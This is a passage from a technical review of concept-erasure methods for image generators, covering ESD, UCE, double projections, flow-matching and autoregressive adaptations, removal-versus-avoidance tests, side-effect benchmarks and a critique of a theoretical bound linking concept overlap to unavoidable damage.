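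In a user study, people compared generated pictures with real works by each artist and found those from ESD-x less similar than those from two methods that only steer generation. The researchers claim that users can't circumvent the erasure even if they have the weights, but later attacks have recovered erased concepts.

### Replacing the concept with a broader one

ESD moves the model away from a concept without specifying what should replace it. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) replaces the target with a chosen anchor, a similar or broader concept. After the edit, a prompt for Grumpy Cat, the internet celebrity, should produce an ordinary cat.

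The researchers first tried training the model to predict noise badly on pictures of the target, but this damaged closely related concepts. They then trained it to make the same prediction for the target as for the anchor:

loss = ‖ε(xₜ, "Grumpy Cat") − sg[ε(xₜ, "cat")]‖²

The symbol sg means that training treats the second prediction as a constant and adjusts only the first. The model being edited makes both predictions, on the assumption that its predictions for "cat" change little during training. Another version, which *Unmasking the Veil* (2024) also describes, pairs the caption "photo of Grumpy Cat" with generated pictures of random cats and uses the ordinary noise-prediction loss.

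Leghettas and Püschel (2026), in *BEM*, show that ESD and concept ablation are two cases of one formula. In terms of noise predictions, it is

ε_target = ε_anchor + s · (ε_anchor − ε_concept)

ESD uses an empty prompt as the anchor and a positive s, so the target lies on the opposite side of the anchor from the concept. Concept ablation uses a named anchor and s = 0, so the target is just the prediction for the anchor. If the model in the earlier example predicts (0.5, 0.5) for "painting", the target is also (0.5, 0.5), whatever the model predicts for "Van Gogh".

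A named anchor makes the outcome easier to predict, but someone has to choose the anchor. "Cat" is a natural substitute for Grumpy Cat, while the right substitute for a church is less obvious. George and colleagues point out that fixed anchors can introduce their own biases.

### Calculating the new weights directly

ESD and concept ablation change the weights through many small training steps. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) finds new weights in a single calculation that takes less than a minute. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, applied it to the matrices that turn the prompt's text vectors into keys and values for cross-attention. If W₀ is one of these matrices and c is the text vector for an artist's name, the layer normally computes W₀·c. The new matrix W should turn c into the output that "art" used to have, and leave a list of other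 concepts as they were:

minimise Σ ‖W·cᵢ − W₀·cᵢ\*‖² + Σ ‖W·pⱼ − W₀·pⱼ‖²

Here the cᵢ are the target concepts, the cᵢ\* are their replacements, and the pⱼ are the concepts to preserve. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

Σ (W·cᵢ − W₀·cᵢ\*)·cᵢᵀ + Σ (W·pⱼ − W₀·pⱼ)·pⱼᵀ = 0

and collecting the terms that contain W gives the solution:

W = (Σ W₀·cᵢ\*·cᵢᵀ + Σ W₀·pⱼ·pⱼᵀ) · (Σ cᵢ·cᵢᵀ + Σ pⱼ·pⱼᵀ)⁻¹

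The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span the whole text space. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes an extra term in the objective that guarantees this.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the text space has two dimensions and W₀ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The artist to erase is (1, 0), the replacement, "art", is (0, 1), and a neighbouring artist on the preservation list is (0.6, 0.8). The new matrix must turn (1, 0) into (0, 1) and keep (0.6, 0.8) fixed. Since (0.6, 0.8) = 0.6 · (1, 0) + 0.8 · (0, 1), the second requirement becomes

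0.6 · (0, 1) + 0.8 · W·(0, 1) = (0.6, 0.8)

so W·(0, 1) = (0.75, 0.25). The edit meets both requirements exactly, but "art" itself was on neither list, and its output has changed drastically. Most of it now lies along (1, 0), which used to be the output for the erased artist. To keep the neighbour fixed after moving the artist, the calculation had to move "art" in the opposite direction.

Real text vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so there is more room to avoid such conflicts, but there is also much more to put on the list. An earlier method, TIME, instead penalised any change to the matrix, whichever concepts it affected. Gandikota and colleagues note that with this penalty, an edit that makes generated doctors female may also make teachers female.

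### Why preserved concepts can still change

Adding "art" to the preservation list doesn't fully solve the problem. The example then has three requirements in two dimensions, and no matrix can meet them all, so the least-squares solution spreads the error among them. It maps the erased artist to (0.18, 0.82) and "art" to (0.24, 0.76), and it moves the neighbour from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.30, 1.10), even though the neighbour was on the list.

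In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compare this to fitting a line through scattered points, where the best line may miss every point. They prove that a preserved concept's output has to move if the concept overlaps with the target, with overlap measured after a rescaling that takes all the listed concepts into account. If this overlap is λ times the target's overlap with itself, the preserved concept's output moves at least λ times as far as the target's. In the example, λ is 0.37, and the artist's output moves by 1.16 while the neighbour's moves by 0.42.

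Their alternative, double projections, treats preservation as a strict condition rather than one term in a sum. It first constructs a replacement for the target by projecting it onto the space that a set of safe concepts spans. The replacement keeps whatever the target shares with those concepts and drops the rest. The method then allows only changes ΔW for which ΔW·p = 0 for every preserved concept p. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that are also at right angles to all the preserved vectors, and x = Uᵀ·c, the solution is

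ΔW = W₀·(c\* − c)·xᵀ·Uᵀ / ‖x‖²

Suppose the target is (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are both the safe concepts and the preserved concepts. The replacement is then (0.6, 0, 0). Only the third direction is perpendicular to both preserved concepts, so if W₀ is the identity matrix, the edit sets the third coordinate to zero and leaves the other two unchanged.

Any unlisted concept with a third coordinate would lose it too. In the two-dimensional example, if the only preserved concept is the neighbour and the replacement is still "art", the method gives the same matrix as UCE, which again maps "art" to (0.75, 0.25). If the preserved concepts span the whole space, the method can't change anything, so a longer list of preserved concepts protects more but leaves less room for erasure.

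The calculation takes a few seconds. Zhang and colleagues tested it on objects and styles in several versions of Stable Diffusion and in FLUX. They report that it removed the targets at least as well as the best existing methods and preserved other concepts better.

### Erasing many concepts

An operator who receives requests from many artists may need to erase hundreds of concepts. Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE with a list of 1,000 artists, erasing some and preserving the rest. Erasing 100 artists left the FID on everyday captions at 15.09, close to the original model's 14.49. Erasing 500 raised it to 72.40 and lowered the CLIP score from 31.32 to 21.06, so the model was failing at ordinary prompts.

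*MACE* (2024) addresses this problem in stages. In the text encoder, the words in a prompt influence one another, so in "a church on a hill", the vector for "hill" may also carry information about the church. MACE first uses a least-squares calculation to remove such traces from the words around the target. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) presents the objective as similar to UCE's, with a factor λ that controls the importance of preservation.

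To erase the target phrase itself, the method then trains a separate low-rank adapter for each concept, using eight images of the concept generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4. Training samples some denoising steps more often than others, because changes at the wrong steps affect the whole course of generation and damage other concepts. Finally, another optimisation merges the adapters into one set of weights.

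The researchers found this most useful for large groups of concepts whose names share words. It improved only slightly on earlier methods for smaller groups or for names without shared words.

### What changes with flow matching

Whether the older methods work on flow-matching transformers, such as FLUX and recent versions of Stable Diffusion, is disputed. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) states that the new design makes earlier techniques ineffective on FLUX, but includes ESD among its baselines. Ko, Kim and Lee (2026), in *MOSAIC*, write that the new architecture rules out applying existing methods directly, yet they train their own adapters with ESD's target, written in velocities:

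v_target = v(xₜ) − η · [v(xₜ, c) − v(xₜ)]

This conversion is exact. If a half-finished image is xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε, where t is the share of noise, then the velocity x₀ − ε equals (xₜ − ε) / (1 − t), so for a given xₜ and t, each noise prediction corresponds to one velocity. The weights in ESD's target, 1 + η and −η, add to 1, so combining velocities with these weights gives the same result as combining the noise predictions and then converting. Leghettas and Püschel also state that the construction carries over to flow-matching transformers.

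The choice of weights to retrain doesn't carry over as easily. ESD-x retrains separate cross-attention layers, but Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* that Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX process text and image together. Using ESD-x on FLUX therefore requires choosing new layers and probably new settings. Kumar and colleagues list ESD, concept ablation and MACE as tied to one type of model. This is true of the original implementations, but ESD's training target isn't tied to one type of model.

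*FlowErase-RL* provides evidence that ESD can perform poorly on the new models. The table shows how often, in percent, FLUX.1-schnell still drew an erased object and how often it still drew other objects. EraseAnything trains adapters for flow-matching transformers, and Differential Vector Erasure changes the velocity during generation without training.

| Method | Erased object (lower is better) | Other objects (higher is better) |
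|---|---|---|
| ESD | 54.8 | 55.4 |
| EraseAnything | 79.0 | 71.7 |
| Differential Vector Erasure | 3.8 | 19.4 |
| *FlowErase-RL* | 0.8 | 98.1 |

ESD's formula can be applied to flow-matching models such as FLUX, but this adaptation affected other objects about as much as the target. It erased artists' styles as well as the new method did. With either method, a classifier recognised the erased style in only 4% of the pictures.

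UCE faces a different difficulty because its calculation needs a known text vector for each concept. Later layers of FLUX receive text vectors that the image has already altered, so those vectors are not known in advance. Kumar and colleagues nevertheless applied UCE to Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. A vision-language model did not detect the erased object in 84% of pictures from the edited Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 87% from the edited FLUX.1-dev, compared with about 5% before editing. The vision-language model still recognised other objects in 82% of pictures from each edited model.

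The results for styles need more caution. On FLUX, UCE scored 67% for removing styles, but by this measure it had no effect, because the vision-language model had already failed to recognise the requested style in 68% of pictures from the unedited model.

Kumar and colleagues edit the layer through which text enters the generator. They replace it with a sparse network that approximates it, then rewrite the features that respond to the target's name so that they give the same output as an empty prompt. On FLUX, this removed 93% of the target objects and preserved 97% of the others. They call the change permanent because the new layer is part of the model, although anyone with a copy of the original layer could put it back.

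### Rewards, blending and several teachers

*FlowErase-RL* doesn't use a target velocity. The model generates a group of pictures from a prompt that names the concept, and an automatic scorer gives each picture a reward rᵢ. Training then makes the better pictures more likely, in proportion to

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

With rewards of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.28, the three values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. For objects and styles, the reward is the CLIP similarity between the picture and the prompt with the concept removed. For example, "a church on a hill" might become "a hill".

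This reward alone would damage the model's other abilities, so some batches use unrelated prompts, with a reward for pictures that match both the prompt and a reference image. The program increases the share of these batches when erasure is going well and reduces it when erasure falls behind. In the test with objects, the CLIP score on ordinary prompts was 31.58, slightly above the unedited model's 31.22. CLIP also supplied the reward, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the pictures improved.

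Leghettas and Püschel modify GEM, keeping its target velocity but changing how training measures errors. The usual squared distance counts errors equally in every direction. Their method learns a measure that can weight errors along the line between the concept and its replacement separately from other errors. For real people and copyrighted characters, at most 1% of the pictures still showed the concept, compared with up to 10% for GEM. The new method preserved other content better than GEM when erasing some concepts and worse when erasing others.

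A picture can also contain several concepts to erase, such as Mario standing beside a polar bear. Ko and colleagues train one adapter per concept and combine the adapters' effects by region. At each early step, they compare the original model's velocity with the velocity under each adapter. The Mario adapter changes the velocity most where Mario is forming, so they use its velocity there, the polar bear adapter's velocity around the bear, and the original model's velocity elsewhere.

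This method, Mosaic, had an erasure success rate of 55% on scenes with two erased characters, compared with 29% for a version of MACE adapted to FLUX and 4% for EraseAnything. The task is therefore far from solved. Mosaic also has to run the model with each adapter at every blended step, and a user with the weights could leave the adapters out.

*FlowErase-OPD* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead combines twelve erasures in a single adapter. It first uses *FlowErase-RL* to make twelve teacher models, each with one concept erased. As a student model generates images, training moves each of its steps closer to the one the relevant teacher would take from the same half-finished image. The original model acts as a thirteenth teacher for ordinary captions, after any words that refer to the erased concepts have been removed. Concepts that are harder to erase from the student appear more often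 in training and are given more weight.

Prompts designed to elicit nudity, one of the twelve concepts, had an average success rate of 6.1% on the student and 8.7% on the single-concept teacher, so combining the erasures didn't weaken them on this measure. Applying *FlowErase-RL* to all twelve concepts at once gave a rate of 23.8%, and applying ESD to all twelve gave 77.9%. *FlowErase-RL* also worsened the FID to 64.7, compared with 21.1 for the student.

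### Generators that draw one token at a time

Autoregressive image generators work more like language models. They represent a picture as a sequence of visual tokens, each standing for a small part of the image, and generate the tokens one after another. For each new token, the model uses the prompt and all the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

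Shakibania and colleagues adapted ESD to these models by applying its formula to the scores z:

z_target = z(no prompt) − η · [z(prompt) − z(no prompt)]

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, and the next one will depict part of a drinks can. Without a prompt, the scores are (1, 1). With the prompt "Coca-Cola", they are (3, 1), which gives the first token a probability of 88%. With η = 1, the target scores are (−1, 1), and the first token's probability falls to 12%.

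A direct translation of ESD failed, however. An earlier method had generated one picture with the prompt and another without it, then compared the scores for the next token. After a few tokens, the two pictures differ, so the comparison includes differences that have nothing to do with the concept. When Shakibania and colleagues tried this on a model called Liquid, its pictures fell apart before the Coca-Cola branding disappeared. Their own method, Obliviate, makes three changes:

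- *A shared picture.* The frozen model generates a picture with the prompt. It then computes both sets of scores from the same earlier tokens, so only the prompt differs.
- *Whole sequences.* Each update uses every token in the picture. With updates on single tokens, the researchers saw no erasure in the first 40 steps, while full sequences began to work within 20.
- *Probabilities instead of single tokens.* Many visual tokens look nearly alike, so forcing the model to choose one particular token would penalise harmless alternatives. Training instead matches the full distribution of probabilities.

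The method reduced Liquid's rate of explicit pictures from 91.58% to 3.15% on Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts designed to defeat erasure. It also brought the detection rate for erased brands close to zero on Liquid, Emu3-Gen and Janus-Pro.

Other autoregressive models, such as Infinity, start with a coarse version of the whole picture and add detail in stages. Kumar and colleagues also applied UCE to two sizes of Infinity. It removed 72% and 75% of the objects it targeted but preserved only 69% of the others. Erasure is less developed for video. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) still listed text-to-video models as future work, though Zhang and colleagues cite two erasure methods for them.

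### Which pictures an erased model should produce

Ideally, erasure would produce the same model as retraining without any pictures of the concept. George and colleagues argue that most erasure methods don't specify how close they come to this ideal. Steering away from a concept can damage similar ones, using an anchor replaces the concept with whatever someone has chosen, and training with a reward can make the model produce the same few safe pictures repeatedly.

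Their method, TILDE, first defines the distribution of pictures that the edited model should produce for each prompt. Let E(x) measure how strongly a picture x shows the concept. Among all distributions whose average E is below a chosen limit, they want the one closest to the original model's distribution p₀, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of distance. Setting the derivative of this problem to zero gives log(p / p₀) + β · E = constant, so

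p(x | prompt) ∝ p₀(x | prompt) · exp(−β · E(x))

A stricter limit means a larger β. Suppose that for "a painting of a field", the original model produces an image in Van Gogh's style 50% of the time, a watercolour 30% of the time and a realistic landscape 20% of the time. If E is zero for the last two and the exponential factor for the first is 0.02, the new probabilities are about 2%, 59% and 39%. The watercolour is still one and a half times as likely as the landscape.

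In practice, E depends on the CLIP similarity between the picture and several descriptions of the concept. Below a threshold, E is zero, so a picture that faintly resembles a Van Gogh incurs no penalty. Above it, the penalty grows exponentially. The researchers train the model with an adapter and a second network, which estimates how each of the original model's denoising steps should change to reach the desired distribution. They report better preservation than earlier methods for objects, styles and characters.

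ESD's starting formula, P(x) / P(c | x)^η, also specifies a distribution, but it has no threshold. With η = 1, a picture with a 0.1% probability of showing Van Gogh's style gets ten times the weight of one with a 1% probability, even though both are acceptable. The formula therefore favours pictures that are as unlike Van Gogh's as possible, which may help explain why ESD degrades neighbouring styles. TILDE's formula gives both pictures the same weight if CLIP places them below the threshold.

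The target still differs from the ideal, which is a model trained without the concept. For the prompt "a painting by Van Gogh", nearly every picture from the original model shows his style. The formula makes the few that don't more likely, and those may be the original model's failures. A model that had never seen his work might produce an ordinary painting instead. The quality of the erasure also depends on CLIP, because the formula doesn't penalise a picture that shows the concept in a way CLIP doesn't recognise.

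## Whether an erased concept is gone, and what else is lost

After an edit, a model may stop drawing churches when prompted, either because it has lost the ability or because it still has the ability but responds to the word "church" with something else. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) call the first case removal and the second avoidance in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*. A diffusion model produces a coherent picture even for a random string of letters, so a coherent picture without a church could come from either kind of edit. The difference matters in practice because people can often make edited models draw erased concepts again.

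### Avoidance and removal

Avoidance changes what the prompt leads to, and UCE probably works this way because it edits only cross-attention matrices. Removal makes pictures of the concept unlikely whatever the input. The simplest candidate for removal is gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict noise badly on pictures of the concept. The task-vector method first retrains a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for inputs that still produce the concept after a first edit, and trains the model against those inputs as well.

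The two kinds of edit should also differ in what the model draws in place of the erased concept. Under avoidance, the prompt no longer guides the model, so its pictures should vary, much as they do without a prompt. Under removal, the prompt still guides the model towards churches, so it should consistently draw the nearest thing it can. Lu and colleagues compared pictures from edits of increasing strength and found roughly this pattern. Gradient ascent and task vectors often converged on one substitute, while ESD gave more varied results. Lu and colleagues concede that avoidance can also lead to a consistent substitute, and that some methods don't fit either category well.

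### Finishing a picture that the original model began

A more direct test starts the edited model from a partly generated image of the erased concept, here a church. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model runs the rest. If the edit only changed how the model responds to the word "church", the edited model should still be able to finish the image.

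The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a classifier found the erased concept. The last column gives the accuracy on the other concepts in the study, which the edit should not have affected. RECE repeats edits like UCE's, each time against text vectors that still produce the concept. ESD-x retrains the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u retrains the other layers.

| Method | Concept found, after 5 steps | Concept found, after 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
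|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 78.0 | 78.0 | – |
| UCE | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task vectors | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

With a plain prompt for the erased concept, the classifier found it in at most 4.4% of each method's outputs. All of these methods would therefore pass the usual test, although UCE's model could still finish more than 40% of the pictures.

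A low figure doesn't prove that the edit removed the concept and nothing else. The three methods with the lowest figures after five steps also did worst on unrelated concepts, and a model that fails at nearly half of its other tasks may fail to finish a church because it is damaged overall. A high figure is ambiguous too, because the original model ran the first steps. After ten steps, the half-finished picture may contain enough of a church that even a model trained without churches could complete it. STEREO's rise from 3.2% to 21.2% could therefore reflect surviving knowledge of churches or just a more complete starting picture. A model that had never seen the concept would be the right comparison, but the study didn't include one.

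Lu and colleagues also cut a square out of the middle of a picture and had the edited model fill it in. The classifier found the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of the results, compared with 77.7% without erasure. These figures are weak evidence about erasure because the classifier saw the whole picture, and the square covered only about 19% of it. CLIP scores for the square alone, which are more informative, fell from 29.5 to 26.9 with UCE and to 22.7 with STEREO, so STEREO's model was less able to restore the missing part.

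### Red cars, blue chairs and wooden birds

An edit can also remove too little or too much on ordinary prompts. Erasing "car" should also remove red cars but leave buses alone. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) measures both problems with a benchmark built from a hierarchy of concepts. It has 11 categories, such as vehicles, and 79 objects within them, such as cars. Prompts can also specify an object's size, colour and material. Each attribute has three values or can be left out, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total.

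In one study, researchers applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and made four pictures per prompt. CLIP recognised the target objects and their variants in 92.7% of the pictures before erasure and in 23.1% to 34.4% afterwards, depending on the method. The edits worked best on prompts close to the plain name, so a model that no longer drew a "car" could still draw a "red car". Accuracy on the concepts that should have been preserved fell from 92.2% to between 53.3% and 66.9%, and it fell most for concepts similar to the target. For example, after erasing "blue couch", none of the edited models could draw a blue chair.

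Erasing a whole category had little effect on its members. After the methods erased "vehicle", CLIP still recognised a vehicle in 91.6% to 95.4% of the pictures of specific vehicles, compared with 95.7% before. In seven of the 11 categories, this recognition rate stayed above 80% for every method. This is not entirely a fault of the methods, because an edit that uses only the word "vehicle" doesn't directly target what the model generates for "bicycle".

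Attributes of the erased object can also move to another one. With "bench" erased, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird could produce a wooden bird. Saha and colleagues looked for such transfers in prompts with two objects and found that erasure made an existing error more common. Measured with CLIP, the second object had the first one's attribute in 35.0% of the pictures before erasure and in 52.1% to 61.1% afterwards. CLIP is unreliable at matching attributes to objects, but three vision-language models gave almost the same results. Attention maps showed the attention for "wooden" shifting from the bench to the bird, which may explain the transfer.

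Saha and colleagues erased an object and all 63 of its variants more effectively one at a time than all at once. For this comparison, they report only how well the target disappeared, not how so many successive edits affected everything else.

In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) attribute both kinds of failure to the use of a single keyword. They instead train on the target in many contexts. For example, they match "Barack Obama waving" to "a man waving", rather than "Barack Obama" to "a man", so that only the identity changes. In methods that edit the cross-attention matrices, this matching would also erase "waving", because the text encoder mixes information from all the words in a prompt, so they blend the contexts only into the vectors for the name. They report that adding this to existing methods improved both erasure and the preservation of other concepts.

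### How much two concepts overlap

If a better choice of prompts improves both, part of the damage must come from the methods rather than the concepts. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) argues that some damage is still unavoidable. On this account, a model represents horses and donkeys with overlapping sets of activations, so an edit that disturbs one set also disturbs the other.

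Their argument uses the output of one cross-attention layer at one denoising step, averaged over the image, so that each prompt p gives a single vector Φ(p). The region of a concept is the set of vectors from all prompts whose pictures show that concept. The researchers enlarge each region to include every point within a distance ρ of it. The entanglement coefficient κ is then the share of the target's enlarged region that other concepts also cover:

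κ = volume of the target's region that other regions cover / volume of the target's region

A value of 0 means no overlap, and 1 means that other concepts cover the whole region. Nobody can calculate these volumes in a space with so many dimensions, so Wang and colleagues estimate κ from samples. They collect activations from 50 prompts for each concept and pick the target's closest neighbours from ten candidates. The estimate is the share of the target's activations that lie near an activation of some neighbour, where "near" means within the typical distance between two of the target's own activations.

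In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the estimates are 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle. A share of 50 samples should be a multiple of 0.02, but four of these five values are not, so the description of the calculation must be incomplete.

The values also vary with the step and layer at which they are measured. At step 25 of 50, the coefficient for castle is 0.27, but at step 10 it is 0.77, almost the same as for horse. Across six layers, it ranges from 0.00 to 0.39. Wang and colleagues rely mainly on the order of the concepts, which is more stable than the values.

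### The bound and its proof

The theorem relates the coefficient to two other quantities:

- *The residual rate ε.* For every possible prompt, the edited model shows the target with a probability of at most ε.
- *The damage γ.* This is an upper limit on how far the edit moves the activations for prompts about other concepts, on average. It measures change inside the network, which need not be visible in the pictures.

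The result is

γ ≥ κ · (1 − ε) / L

The first assumption is that if two activations are a distance d apart, the probability that the picture shows the concept can differ by at most L · d, where L is a smoothness constant. This must hold both for activations from different prompts and for activations from the same prompt in the original and edited models. The second assumption is that any successful erasure moves every activation in the target's region by at least some distance Δ.

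The proof has three steps:

1. Take a prompt for which the original model always draws a horse. The edit lowers the probability of a horse from 1 to at most ε. By the smoothness assumption, 1 − ε can be at most L times the distance that the activation moved, so it moved by at least (1 − ε) / L.
2. Other concepts cover a share κ of the horse region. The proof takes this to mean that at least a share κ of the prompts about other concepts have activations in the overlap, and that the edit moves those activations by at least the same distance.
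3. The average movement over all prompts about other concepts is therefore at least κ · (1 − ε) / L.

Wang and colleagues estimate L at 0.174 from prompt variations on the unedited model. With a residual rate of 5%, activations in the target's region must move by at least 0.95 / 0.174 ≈ 5.5. The average damage is then at least 0.81 · 5.5 ≈ 4.4 for horse and 0.27 · 5.5 ≈ 1.5 for castle. With equal constants, the lower limit for horse is always three times the limit for castle, but with the coefficients from step 10 the two limits would be nearly the same.

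The tests of the assumptions don't cover the most important case, the comparison between the original model and the edited one. The proof relies on that comparison, but the researchers compared only prompts within the original model. An edit could suppress horses in a later layer and leave the measured activation unchanged. The researchers also chose L large enough to cover all the pairs of prompts they measured, so the absence of violations among those pairs is no surprise.

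For the second assumption, they measured six methods that erase "horse", and all six moved the horse activations. TRUST, which retrains only the units most closely linked to the target, moved them by 15.8 on average. It moved the activations for neighbouring concepts by 8.8 and for unrelated ones by 3.1. But SEOT, which changes the prompt's vectors during generation, removed castles from 98% of the pictures without causing measurable movement at another layer they examined. The theorem covers such a method only if the activations move at the chosen layer.

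### From overlap in volume to average damage

The second step of the proof needs the share of other prompts that fall in the target's region, but the coefficient κ measures the share of the target's region that other concepts cover. These can be very different. Suppose there are 100 other concepts with regions as large as the horse region. Donkeys cover half of the horse region, and the other 99 concepts don't overlap it, so κ is 0.5. If prompts are spread evenly within each region, half of the donkey prompts fall in the overlap, which is only 0.5% of all prompts about other concepts. The average damage could be a hundred times smaller than the theorem requires.

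Wang and colleagues recognise that this step needs a separate assumption, which they state in the appendix. They write that the assumption holds when the activations are spread roughly evenly within each region, but the example meets that condition and still breaks the assumption. Averaging only over close neighbours would narrow the gap but not close it, because several neighbours can together cover the target's region even if most of each neighbour's region lies outside it.

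The other half of the second step is also doubtful. If a prompt produces a horse with probability g, the reasoning in the first step implies that erasing horses must move the prompt's activation by at least (g − ε) / L. A prompt that produces only donkeys has g = 0, so its activation doesn't have to move at all. The proof claims "by continuity" that nearby activations move by the full amount too, but this doesn't follow from the smoothness assumption.

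A weaker claim still holds. Erasure must change the model's response to any prompt that would otherwise have produced the target, whatever else the prompt was about. How much this impairs the model's ability to generate a concept such as "donkey" is an empirical question, and the coefficient may still help predict the answer.

### Thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods on the five concepts. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which CLIP no longer detected the target concept when the prompt named it. It also shows the model's accuracy on neighbouring concepts after erasure, as a percentage of its original accuracy.

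| Method | Target absent | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| EraseDiff | 79.4 | 73.4 |
| CPE | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 71.5 |
| SAFREE | 91.4 | 64.7 |
| SAeUron | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| SalUn | 93.7 | 58.4 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 |

No method exceeded both 90% in the first column and 80% in the second. STEREO's published figure of 99.8% doesn't match its results on the five concepts, which average 98.5%, but the difference doesn't affect the comparison.

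The researchers also measured recurrence with prompts that describe a concept's usual surroundings without naming it. The original model drew the concept in 58.7% of these images. STEREO reduced this to 3.5% and SEOT to 24.5%, so SEOT kept neighbouring concepts but let the erased one recur more often. These figures are averages over 100 to 235 prompts per concept, whereas ε in the theorem is a limit for every possible prompt, so the true ε must be at least as high as the average and is probably much higher.

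SAeUron, which suppresses features of a sparse autoencoder during generation, did poorly in both respects. Wang and colleagues present it as a method that spares neighbouring concepts, but it preserved 82% to 86% of them when erasing horse or cat and only 4.3% when erasing dog. They suppressed a single feature per concept and left out castle because the published features don't cover it.

For STEREO, the damage closely follows the coefficient. It preserved 32.0% of the neighbours for castle, 27.6% for cat, 14.7% for horse, 13.8% for bear and 1.8% for dog. AdvUnlearn, which also trains against inputs that bring the concept back, shows the same order but does much less damage, preserving 83.1% of the neighbours for castle and 63.1% for dog. ESD shows no such pattern. It preserved the most neighbours, 93.5%, for dog, which has the highest coefficient.

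Wang and colleagues then tested four of the methods on snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car. As the coefficient rose from 0.37 to 0.83, average preservation fell from 65.0% to 58.8%. On the same concepts, ESD preserved between 74% and 82% of the neighbours, while STEREO preserved between 16% and 27%. Preservation therefore depended far more on the method than on the overlap.

Many of the neighbours are also kinds of the target. The five for "dog" are puppy, Labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, so STEREO's 1.8% means that the model stopped drawing dogs. Someone who wanted dogs erased would call that a success. So would Saha and colleagues, who count a surviving car as a failure to erase "vehicle". Wang and colleagues count the loss of these neighbours as damage because their classifier picks one label from a list of 65 that has separate entries for "labrador" and "dog".

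This also affects the coefficient. For horse, mares alone account for 0.78 of the 0.81, while donkeys cover 0.41 of the region, zebras 0.30 and mules 0.22. Castle's neighbours include palaces and cathedrals, which are different kinds of building, and STEREO still lost two thirds of its neighbours. That is clearer evidence of unwanted damage than the result for dogs, though castle has the lowest coefficient of the five.

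The researchers also tested the bound directly by measuring how far edits moved the activations for neighbouring concepts. STEREO moved them by 75.9 for castle and by 233 to 257 for the four animals. Dividing κ · (1 − ε) by these distances gives nearly the same L each time, from 0.0032 to 0.0035, which they take as a sign that STEREO operates at the bound.

But the coefficients and the distances come from different layers. At the layer where the researchers measured the distances, the coefficients are 0.39 for castle, 0.36 for cat, 0.61 for horse, 0.91 for bear and 0.76 for dog. With these values, L would range from about 0.0015 to 0.0050, and the agreement would disappear.

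### SDXL and FLUX

On SDXL, Wang and colleagues tested only ESD, with three concepts. ESD preserved 90.9% of the neighbours for cat (coefficient 0.65), 85.0% for castle (0.72) and 77.1% for dog (0.92). As predicted, preservation fell as the coefficient rose, but three concepts would fall in that order by chance one time in six. Erasure was weakest for dog, at 77%, so a stronger edit can't explain why the fewest neighbours were preserved there. The coefficient for castle was 0.72 on SDXL but 0.27 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the coefficient describes how a particular model represents a concept, and developers would have to estimate it again for each model.

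On FLUX, where text and image share attention layers, the researchers couldn't usefully estimate the coefficient. A substitute measure came out close to 1 even for aeroplanes and teapots, so the theorem is untested on this type of model. ESD still did large damage to neighbouring concepts. It removed the target from 78–85% of the pictures but preserved only 35.6–40.5% of the neighbours, while unrelated concepts kept at least 95% of their accuracy.

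In *FlowErase-RL*'s tests, ESD on FLUX damaged other objects about as much as the target. Wang and colleagues' version retrains only the matrices that produce keys and values for the image, which may be why unrelated concepts survived.

### Methods designed to protect neighbours

Three of the thirteen methods aim specifically to limit damage. TRUST changes only selected units, CPE trains small gates with a loss that penalizes changes to other concepts, and SAFREE adjusts how strongly it filters the prompt. The strongest evidence for such methods is the comparison between CPE and STEREO. Both erased the target almost completely when the prompt named it, but CPE preserved 71.9% of the neighbours and STEREO only 18.0%. Most of STEREO's damage was therefore avoidable, even if the overlap between concepts makes some damage unavoidable. CPE also kept 99.6% of the accuracy on unrelated concepts.

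UCE might also do better than the table shows, because Wang and colleagues left its preservation list empty. For concepts with little overlap, some methods came close to a clean erasure. SEOT removed castles from 98.0% of the pictures and preserved 98.2% of the neighbours. ESD removed snakes from 97.9% of the pictures and preserved 81.3% of the neighbours.

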